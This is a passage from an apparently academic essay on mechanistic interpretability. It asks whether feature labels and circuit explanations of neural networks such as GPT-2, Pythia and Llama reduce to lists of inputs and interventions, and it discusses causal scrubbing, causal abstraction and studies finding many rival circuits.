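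But a high score isn't always evidence about the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test in which a model sees short passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In 1,001 stored runs for features of GPT-2 small, the models judged 83.8% of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A rule that only counted the marks, without reading the label, got 96.9%. The software that built the test had put an average of 3.6 marks in the passages that didn't activate the feature and 1.9 in those that did. (The rule has to know how many marks the non-activating passages carry. A version without that information got 90.2% on 500 new features, against 84.4% for the models.)

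In this test, the passages that fit the label were almost exactly the ones with fewer marks, much as the correct answer was almost always option A in some of the training data for language models. Chen found no sign that the models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features were wrong. On ordinary passages without such cues, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given a label for a different feature. So the labels carry information, but the predictions made from them leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

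### Whether a label has earned its wording

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether labels still fit when the same content appears in another form. Serbian has two alphabets, and a simple program can convert text from one to the other without changing a word. Karne chose features of Gemma 3 27B that activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. At layer 53, these features failed to activate on 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of Serbian versions in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% of Serbian versions in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" did not activate on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier. Karne recorded activations only at the end of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active earlier, but that wouldn't explain why the alphabet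 mattered.

A manual check of some of the features that failed showed that their labels were largely accurate for the texts that activated them most. But "Olympic athletes, in languages and alphabets the model has seen often" would have fitted those texts just as well, so they gave no reason to prefer the shorter label, which covers more cases than anyone had checked. The shorter label was still a reasonable guess, since features of this kind activated on about two-thirds of the Cyrillic sentences.

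A defender of lists can say that a label is only an abbreviation for the cases behind it. Coextensive labels are then equally correct, and researchers can choose whichever is easier to remember. But people also use labels to decide what to expect from new inputs. Someone who monitors a model with a feature called "deception" needs it to activate on deception that nobody has tested yet, and for that purpose the difference between two labels that fit the same observed cases can be important. (Saul Kripke's problem about rule-following raises a similar doubt about any finite set of cases.)

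Even a label that fits every possible input may leave out what a feature does. Liu and colleagues describe a feature that activates on words about cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among features whose inputs and outputs they could both describe reliably, the two descriptions weren't equivalent for 70.7%. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a feature that seemed toLabel "AI self-disclaimer", judging by the texts that activated it most strongly. When the feature was turned up, the model's texts suggested a more general label, about a way of structuring text across many topics.

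Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tried to avoid cases altogether. They object that the usual labels describe what a feature's examples have in common rather than what the feature represents. They trained a model to write a label from the feature's direction in activation space, without seeing any texts that activate it. But both the training labels and the labels used for grading came from such texts. In the best setting, the new labels agreed with the grading labels for 52% to 56% of features in general and for 80.5% of those at the start of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues recognise that this score can't show which label is better when the two disagree.

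A feature label's wording is justified by cases where it correctly predicts the network's response and alternative wordings do not. To choose between "pet" and "animal in a collar", a researcher can show the network a pet dog without a collar. No picture could help a researcher choose between "has three sides" and "has three angles", because every polygon with three sides also has three angles.

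## Adding interventions to the list of cases

If two labels fit every possible picture, a researcher can't distinguish them by testing pictures. But a researcher with access to the network can also change what happens inside it and record the result.

Adding interventions gives defenders of lists their best argument. Philosophers who disagree about frogs often appeal to what would have happened, but nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs with a different kind of fly. Researchers can rerun a network with any internal number set to a new value. They can therefore check a claim such as "If this state had been different, the answer would have been different" and add the result to the list as another case.

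The intervention list is as extensional as the complete list, since it only pairs each output with an input and a set of overwritten values. But it grows quickly. For a toy network with four yes-or-no inputs and eight 16-bit hidden numbers, the list has about 5 × 10³⁹ entries if a researcher may leave each hidden number alone or set it to any of its 65,536 values.

Each entry records a whole run, so it takes some care to work out what one component did. Researchers usually credit a component with the change in output when they patch it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this change includes interaction effects as well as the effect that passes through the component. For example, when a circuit checks whether two digits match, the effect of changing the first depends on the second, so no single number is the first digit's own contribution.

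Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two further problems. Researchers who remove components one at a time miss both members of a pair that can replace each other, like Cummins's kidneys. Also, when one state affects a second and the second affects a third, the first need not affect the third. For example, changing the first might change the second from 1 to 2, while the third depends only on whether the second is zero.

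A defender of lists can accept all of this. The full list includes the runs with both components removed, and it records whether the third state changed. Researchers run into these difficulties when they look at only a small part of the list or summarise it with one number per component.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal scrubbing*, turned such cases into a test of explanations. It goes roughly like this:

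1. A researcher writes the explanation as a graph of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step.
2. For each part, the researcher picks another input at random for which the explanation gives that step the same value, and copies in the part's activation from a run on that input. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from any input at all.
3. If the network still does about as well as before, the explanation has passed.

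Before the test, the researcher may rewrite the network. Chan and colleagues always allow the researcher to replace the mapping under study with another that returns the same output for every input, a condition they call "extensional equality". For example, a researcher can rewrite an activation as the sum of its component along some direction and the remainder, and then claim that only that component matters.

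The same rule allows useless rewrites, such as a lookup table that returns the same outputs. Intervening on the table would show how the table works, not how the network does. Chan and colleagues accept this limitation. They designed the method to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, not to guarantee that it describes a mechanism.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a forum post, objects that the method can't distinguish hypotheses that give the same output for every input. A commenter replied that this isn't true in general. For example, quicksort and mergesort both sort lists, but a hypothesis that breaks quicksort into several steps and assigns each to a part of the network will fail the test if the network uses mergesort.

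The task of telling whether two digits differ shows why the number of steps in a hypothesis matters. Every correct network passes a test of the one-step hypothesis "the output is 1 when the digits differ". Suppose instead that a researcher claims that a certain internal state records whether both digits are 1. This is false for the digits 1 and 0, and also for 0 and 0, so the test may copy the state from the second run into the first. If the state holds the sum of the digits instead, copying changes it from 1 to 0, and the output changes from 1 to 0 when the hypothesis predicts that it will stay at 1.

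### A circuit and a network that match

Causal abstraction makes the comparison between a network and a simpler model more exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this condition:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed model, such as a network, and H is the simple one. Lᵢ is L with intervention i applied, and "Run" gives the values of all the variables at the end of a run. The map τ translates the network's values into values for the simple model, and ω translates the intervention. The condition holds if running the network with the intervention and translating the result always gives the same values as running the simple model with the translated intervention.

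Their example of a simple model is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It uses a gate called XNOR, which returns 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ. B₁ applies XNOR to A₁ and A₂, B₂ applies it to A₃ and A₄, and C applies it to B₁ and B₂. So C is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists give people and animals the same task with pairs of shapes or faces. Chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

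The network for this task has two hidden layers, each with four numbers:

1. The first layer computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, replacing negative results with zero. The first two numbers add up to *p*, the size of the difference within the first pair, and the other two add up to *q*, the difference within the second pair.
2. The second layer computes *p* − *q* and *q* − *p*, again replacing negative results with zero, and also passes on *p* and *q*.
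3. The output is |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*), or zero if that is negative.

The factor is 0.99 because with a factor of 1 the output would always be zero.

The alignment map sets B₁ to 1 if the first two numbers in the first layer are equal, and to 0 otherwise. It sets B₂ in the same way, using the other two numbers. It sets C to 1 if the output is zero, and to 0 if it is positive. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second layer.

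| Inputs and intervention | First layer | Output | C according to the map | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, with the first two hidden numbers copied from the row above | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, with the first two hidden numbers set to 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

The third row tests whether copying the two numbers has the same effect as setting B₁ to 0 in the circuit, as well as testing the network's answers. With B₁ and B₂ both 0, C becomes 1 in the circuit, and the network gives the same result.

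### Settings that no input produces

In the last row of the table, the network does not match the circuit. The first two hidden numbers are equal, so the map sets B₁ to 1, but the network behaves as though the first pair of inputs differed.

A different map could correct that row, but no map of this kind would be right for every setting. The network treats differences of 0, 1 and 200 as distinct. (For 200 and 1, the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which is positive.) B₁ and B₂ each have only two values, so neither can represent all three differences as distinct.

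*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) avoids such problems by leaving the map undefined for hidden values that no input produces. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the first two hidden numbers can be 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, but never 1 and 1. If researchers use only combinations that occur, the circuit and the network always agree.

This restriction is reasonable, because what a network does at settings it never reaches may reveal little about how it normally works. But it means that only a selected part of the intervention list supports the claim that this network implements the XNOR circuit. A defender of lists can answer that the selection needs no outside information, since anyone can run every input and record which hidden values occur, but this assumes that everyone agrees on which inputs to run.

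### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a problem with the choice of inputs. Its example is a model with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which must be both 0 or both 1. X₃ copies X₁, X₄ copies X₂, and the output, X₅, copies X₃. X₁ clearly determines the output, and X₂ is irrelevant.

The simple model is a chain in which Y₁ determines Y₂ and Y₂ determines Y₃. Suppose a researcher matches Y₁ with X₂, the irrelevant input, Y₂ with X₃, and Y₃ with X₅. For both allowed inputs, all the matched values agree. They also agree when the researcher intervenes on the middle of the chain. For example, if the inputs are 0 and 0 and the researcher sets X₃ to 1, the output becomes 1, as the chain predicts. So the chain counts as a valid abstraction, even though it identifies the wrong input as the cause. If the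 inputs were 1 and 0, the chain would predict 0, but the model being explained would return 1.

According to the post, interpretability research aims to understand the "intensional properties of algorithms" and perhaps to use that understanding to predict what an algorithm will do on new inputs. On this view, the chain is wrong about the mechanism even for the two inputs where all its predictions are right. This is the post's reply to the objection that the chain is a perfectly good abstraction as long as the inputs are always equal.

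A commenter answered that causal models always depend on assumptions about their inputs. For any given abstraction, the commenter showed how to construct a model where the abstraction works on the old inputs and fails on a new one. The post's author agreed and was not surprised, because nobody should expect an abstraction to guarantee anything about new inputs. The author objected instead that an abstraction can misrepresent the mechanism.

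Another suggestion was to add the condition "X₁ = X₂" to the explanation. Researchers may well want explanations that hold only for typical inputs, and these should include the conditions under which they hold. The author agreed that this condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the chain a good explanation of the mechanism.

A defender of lists can add interventions to the list, which is a better reply than adding the condition. Even if the data never contain the inputs 1 and 0, a researcher can set X₁ to 1 and leave X₂ at 0, and the result refutes the chain. The list with interventions therefore does contain the fact that X₁ is responsible.

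But the defender now needs a setting that no allowed input produces, and the XNOR example worked only because researchers excluded such settings. One could allow them for inputs and exclude them for hidden states, which seems sensible in these two small examples. This would be harder to justify in a large network, because one layer's hidden states are the next layer's inputs.

### Finding variables that no neuron stores

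Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of neurons. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a small model that stores two digits as a point and rotates it by 20 degrees. The digits 1 and 1 become roughly 1.28 and 0.60. Neither number is one of the digits, but reversing the rotation recovers both. Similarly, in a network trained on the task of comparing two pairs, researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but found a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

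More general changes of variables can produce odder results. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task, in which D₁ computes whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. D₁ has no effect on the output, and no single variable records whether the second pair matches. But a researcher can calculate this from D₁ and D₂, because the second pair matches exactly when they are equal. With B₂ defined that way, the original XNOR circuit is an abstraction of this one.

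To hold B₁ at 1, a researcher must set D₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. This is a strange intervention because it rewires part of the circuit as well as setting a state to a chosen value. If the list can include any amount of rewiring, it's no longer obvious that its entries describe the circuit being explained.

### Any algorithm in any network

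Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what follows if researchers may use any reversible alignment map they like. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
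4. The network has room for the algorithm, with neurons to stand for its steps in the right order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, they prove that *every* algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. The interventions in the theorem use only values that arise from some input or from earlier interventions of the same kind.

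The two-digit task shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose the first layer of a network just stores the two digits, and later layers use the sum rule. A researcher wants to show that the network follows the two-question rule instead. For the digits 1 and 0, as before, forcing the answer to "both?" to yes should give an output of 0. So the researcher picks an unused hidden state from which the network returns 0, and has the map count it as "digits 1 and 0, with the answer to 'both?' forced to yes". Repeating this for every combination gives a perfect match, even though the check for whether both digits are 1 is in the map and not in the network.

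The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

They also tested how easy such maps are to learn. They measured *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Each intervention patches part of a hidden state, as in the third row of the XNOR table.

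One experiment used a small three-layer network trained to compare two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network keeps the intermediate answers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those answers are kept. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

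Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia language models completing sentences like the one about John giving Mary the drink. They tested an algorithm that records which of the two names is repeated and then chooses the other. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned to complete such sentences correctly. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly when the models had random weights.

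The theorem doesn't explain this result, because the models with random weights can't do the task and so don't satisfy the fifth assumption. The most likely explanation is that the map learned to do the task and used the model only to turn hidden states into words. A further test by Sutter and colleagues supports this: when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low.

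One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough. Geiger and colleagues remark that the maps in these experiments were strikingly hard to find, but this was much more true of this algorithm than of the others.

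### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, as most interpretability research already does. Linear maps also gave more believable results in the experiment with Pythia, where their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them towards linear maps, but they can't justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

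The restriction to linear maps can also exclude real mechanisms. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols sometimes store the symbols as a sum of vectors. Each vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its length encodes the position. A linear map can't separate the positions, because the vectors for the same symbol at different positions lie along the same line. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

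Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose allowing only maps onto parts of the activation space that are consistent with the rules linguists use to describe a language. This would exclude many arbitrary maps. It would help less in choosing between two grammars that generate the same sentences, because the allowed maps would depend on which grammar was used.

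The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued against the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects its states to the computation's, because almost anything would then implement almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem from Sutter's group as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even to accounts that require a causal match.

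### Letting predictions decide

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some reversible alignment map connects with it, and they don't try to block the theorem. They find little to object to in even the strangest of these maps on an interventionist view of explanation such as Woodward's, because someone who had the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts and could change one variable without disturbing the others.

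They deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. As far as they can see, such a claim would be enough if we only wanted to understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one time. But we almost always want more. We see a small sample of what a network does and want to know about the rest. We may also want to predict what it will do after further training. And a task such as summarising text is open-ended, so no list of test cases fully defines it.

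Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she uses the XNOR procedure and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should manage shapes and arrows without more lessons. If she fails, we would conclude that she hadn't learned a general idea of sameness. A map built case by case doesn't support the prediction about arrows, because it has no entry for them. Geiger and colleagues expect explanations to support predictions like this only when the variables are "native" to the way the system works.

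Some evidence for this comes from language models. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables and found that these helped to predict how a model would do on variants of a task. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variant changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

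This reply seems right about why the strange maps are useless. But it won't satisfy someone who thinks that a network either follows the two-question rule or doesn't, because it makes the difference between the two rules depend on which explanation is more useful to us. The reply also changes how we should judge the chain with the wrong input, since that chain predicts perfectly well if the two inputs will always be equal.

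### Whether "good" can be put in a list

The appeal to prediction seems at first to help the defender of lists. Researchers can set some cases aside, predict them from the explanation and count how many predictions are correct, as they did in the test with new names. Predictions about learning can go on the list too, since researchers can train a copy of the network and record what it does. Evans could only imagine doing this with speakers who learn a new word.

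But a good explanation can't depend on accuracy alone. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches the XNOR circuit except that it treats one pair of unlike inputs as alike. A second circuit with this exception built in matches the network perfectly, so by that circuit the network makes no mistakes. The same problem arises with the induction head that sometimes copies the wrong token. To say that the network *misrepresents* the pair, we have to prefer the XNOR circuit even though it is less accurate. We might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

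In a fixed programming language, people can measure simplicity by counting symbols and agree on which of two programs is shorter. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that people and networks both learn in ways that favour short descriptions. But length is a property of a program rather than of the mapping it computes, since the rules x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 have different lengths but the same input–output pairs. A defender of lists who chooses between these rules by length is comparing the rules themselves, which Church called treating functions in intension.

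The map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues is harder to exclude. It covers every possible input and makes no wrong predictions within the theorem's range of interventions, so no score calculated from those cases can count against it. But nobody could build it without already knowing what the network does in each case. An explanation generalises if it correctly predicts cases that weren't used to find it, and a list of a network's cases doesn't record which ones the researcher used. Someone could make another list that describes the researcher's method as well as the network. For every sample a researcher might start from, it would give the explanation that the method would produce and how well that explanation predicts the remaining cases.

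## How many explanations fit the same interventions

Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that interventions can't rule out any algorithm that solves the task if researchers may use any alignment map. Researchers usually allow only simple maps, though, and they can count how many explanations still pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Several studies from 2026 looked for rival explanations inside language models.

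### A network with six hidden neurons

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to tell whether two digits differ, the task that the sum rule and the two-question rule both solve. They then looked for explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values are always 0 or 1.

Some interpretability researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its neurons. Others start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Each approach has two stages, and more than one candidate passed at each of these four stages.

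| Stage | Test | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit | It gives the network's answer for every input when run without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Interpret the circuit | Each neuron's activations can be divided into 0s and 1s so that it acts as a logic gate on the neurons before it | 536 per circuit, on average |
| Propose an algorithm | Some neurons match its intermediate steps perfectly under interventions | Both of the two tried |
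| Locate the algorithm | The same test, applied to every group of neurons | 159 matches for the two algorithms |

The interventions in the last two stages are patches from one run into another. With four possible inputs, there are 16 ways to choose the two runs, and a match is perfect if it predicts the output correctly in all 16.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

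### How different the rivals are

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. But some of their published examples conflict much less than you would expect from the counts.

In a second network of the same size, 4 of the 56 formulas tested had perfect matches. One is "not both, and at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same formula with yes and no swapped at each step, and its matches use the same neurons. The other two add an unnecessary check. So all four compute whether at least one digit is 1 and whether both are, as the two-question rule does.

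A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. In one circuit from this network, a neuron counts as a different logic gate depending on where researchers draw the line between 0 and 1.

| Digits | Activation above −0.003? | Activation above 0.321? |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | yes | yes |
| One 0 and one 1 | yes | no |
| Both 1 | no | no |
| **Resulting label** | "not both" | "neither" |

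Both labels are accurate, and in this case at least, each partly describes the same state. The neuron's activation must fall as the number of 1s rises, so it also orders the inputs by their sum. The search couldn't return "the sum" because it allowed only variables with two values.

Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only trivially, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit. But these points don't account for every competing explanation. In the second network, for example, either of two neurons could be matched with the question "at least one?".

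### Circuits that share almost nothing

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits, small sets of connections that can complete sentences like the one about John giving Mary the drink when every other connection is set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the circuit they had already found.

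This produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, though they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. The circuits from 20 searches averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Searches without the penalty gave almost the same result, with 20 shared connections.

It would be natural to conclude that GPT-2 contains many separate mechanisms for this task, but another of their measurements counts against this. When they removed the smaller circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet 93% of the larger circuit was still in place. So the two circuits aren't complete mechanisms working side by side. Either the few connections they share are essential, or the leftover connections interfere with the rest. (The search also rewarded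 circuits whose removal damaged performance.)

Chen and colleagues found three connections that reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. When they prohibited all three, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when they divided the sentences by the order of the two names, they found good circuits for each kind of sentence that used none of the three.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model will have many faithful circuits with little overlap. The model's output is roughly a sum of many small contributions. These contributions have so many possible subsets that some very different ones have nearly the same total. If the correct name leads by a clear margin, these small differences don't change the answer.

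*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied a similar question about individual neurons. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model should answer "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question asking who the main character is. The model then answered "Simba". Yavuz did this for up to 11 questions in each of three models, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

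| Model | Questions | Patching all 12 neurons changed the answer | Two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer. The effects of the chosen neurons were mostly additive, so the separate subsets seem less like different mechanisms than like different groups of neurons whose combined effect is large enough to change the answer. The model's confidence matters for the same reason, since a smaller lead takes less combined effect to overturn. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative.

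### Two studies that seem to disagree

Circuits with different connections might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the circuits they studied do. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports circuits that do different things and presents this finding as a response to their study.

Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of tokens. They used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a mixture of all four. Three samples for each model and token set gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands shared on average between 37% and 76% of their connections, depending on the model.

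If the model handled rare tokens in a special way, the connections found only with rare tokens should help mainly with rare tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the connections specific to one band to the strict core, which is the set of connections that all the circuits shared. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band itself. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked.

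They also checked that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In these six, the connections found for one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale studied the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small and varied the method instead of the text. He or she combined published search procedures, kinds of ablation, scores and other settings in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most important and how widely the circuit was spread. Two combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement named the early layers as most important, and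 the next most common named the late ones.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the tokens were | How the analyst searched |
| Size of circuits | Chosen to keep most of the model's accuracy | From 10 to 10,000 connections |
| Overlap | 37% to 76% on average between bands | 4% for the median pair |
| Main test of sameness | Whether connections found in one band help in others | Whether two circuits get the same examples right |

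Mahale bases the argument that the circuits really differ on a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.015. Kappa is 1 if two circuits always agree about which examples they get right, and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy was about 51% at the low end. If the test was a choice between two names, those circuits were hardly better than guessing and don't explain how the model succeeds. At the high end, accuracy reached 95%, and a low kappa there means only that the circuits made their few mistakes on different examples.

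The circuits in the Pythia study may be no different in this respect. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but their average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, so chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 79% to 92%. The stronger evidence that the circuits do the same thing is that connections found in one band help in the others, and Mahale didn't run that test.

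The two studies therefore don't conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits can have different connections without relying on different mechanisms. Mahale shows that analysts who make different reasonable choices may describe the same model differently. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, but when the circuits were the same size and the statements covered only which layers matter most, the statements still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

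### Perhaps there is no fact to find

One response is that nothing makes any one of these rival explanations the right one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions. Balcarras's argument that a speaker who has one grammar has many would lead to a similar view of language. If this response is correct, an intervention list is enough in the strongest sense, because once two explanations agree on every entry, no further fact determines which is right.

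The number of explanations alone doesn't establish this, because none of these studies used the whole list of possible interventions. Méloux and colleagues copied activations that arise from four inputs, though they could have set the neurons to any values. Sometimes there clearly is a fact about which explanation is correct. Engineers who write a network by hand to sort a sequence know that it sorts, and Sun and Toneva could distinguish such networks from ones that count.

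### Perhaps the tests miss it

There might instead be a right explanation that the usual tests fail to identify. Rai, Geva and Yao give good evidence that this happens in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. On their measure, a circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model with the circuit's contribution removed.

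| Circuit found using | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores as well as the others, so you can't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. The same may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit also work for the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens appeared, so it isn't surprising that their circuits transferred better.

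The results also depend on the kind of intervention. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities, which shrank the right answer's lead by 27%. But replacing their activations with ones from questions about other cities changed almost nothing, so the neurons apparently carried no information about the particular city. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a similar contrast in Mamba-2, a language model that isn't a transformer. Changing the signal they had used to pick out certain heads barely affected the model's predictions, while suppressing the output of those heads did great damage. A second set of heads, with only 13 of 254 in common with the first, had at least as large an effect.

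*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind such tests. For example, researchers often assume that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

Missing such facts is a problem for anyone who relies on a few interventions, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the full intervention list is enough. In each case, researchers noticed the problem by adding entries to the list, such as a new variant of the task or another kind of replacement. More detailed outputs can also narrow the choice of explanations. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that some pairs of circuits shared only 6% of their connections when the circuits only had to get the name right. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%.

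The claim that functional explanations can be restated as lists of inputs and outputs would be difficult to defend if two explanations predicted the same results for every possible intervention but only one was correct. None of these studies describes such a case, and it is hard to see how an experiment on the network could reveal one.

### Perhaps the rivals are one explanation

Finally, researchers may be counting one explanation many times because they describe it in too much detail. This fits the formulas that differ only by swapping yes and no, the neurons whose effects add up, the Pythia connections that help in every band, and the theorem about sums of small contributions. Similarly, two samples of voters with nobody in common can both predict the same election.

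It fits Mahale's results less well. "Mostly the early layers" and "mostly the late layers" aren't the same claim at different levels of detail, even if some of the circuits behind them were too poor to support any claim.

If the rival explanations are all the same explanation, the intervention list may contain everything about how the network behaves, but researchers still need a rule for which differences between descriptions to ignore. Church left this question open for rules in general. Sun and Toneva argue that defining "the same algorithm" without first choosing a level of abstraction has absurd consequences, so they define interpretations relative to a chosen level.

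Once researchers have chosen such a rule, they can use the list to apply it. For example, they might count two circuits as the same mechanism if the connections specific to each help equally in both conditions. But in the smallest Pythia model, connections found in one band helped only 81% as much in the other bands as in their own. The list contains that number, but researchers can't use the list to determine whether 81% is close enough.

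## What is lost when an explanation is replaced by a list

Even if the intervention list fully describes how a network behaves, people might lose something by discarding the explanation. Critics of lists say an explanation can help people predict new cases, save them a great deal of work, show what the cases have in common, and give the reasons for particular outputs.

### Sums that nobody has tried

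In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

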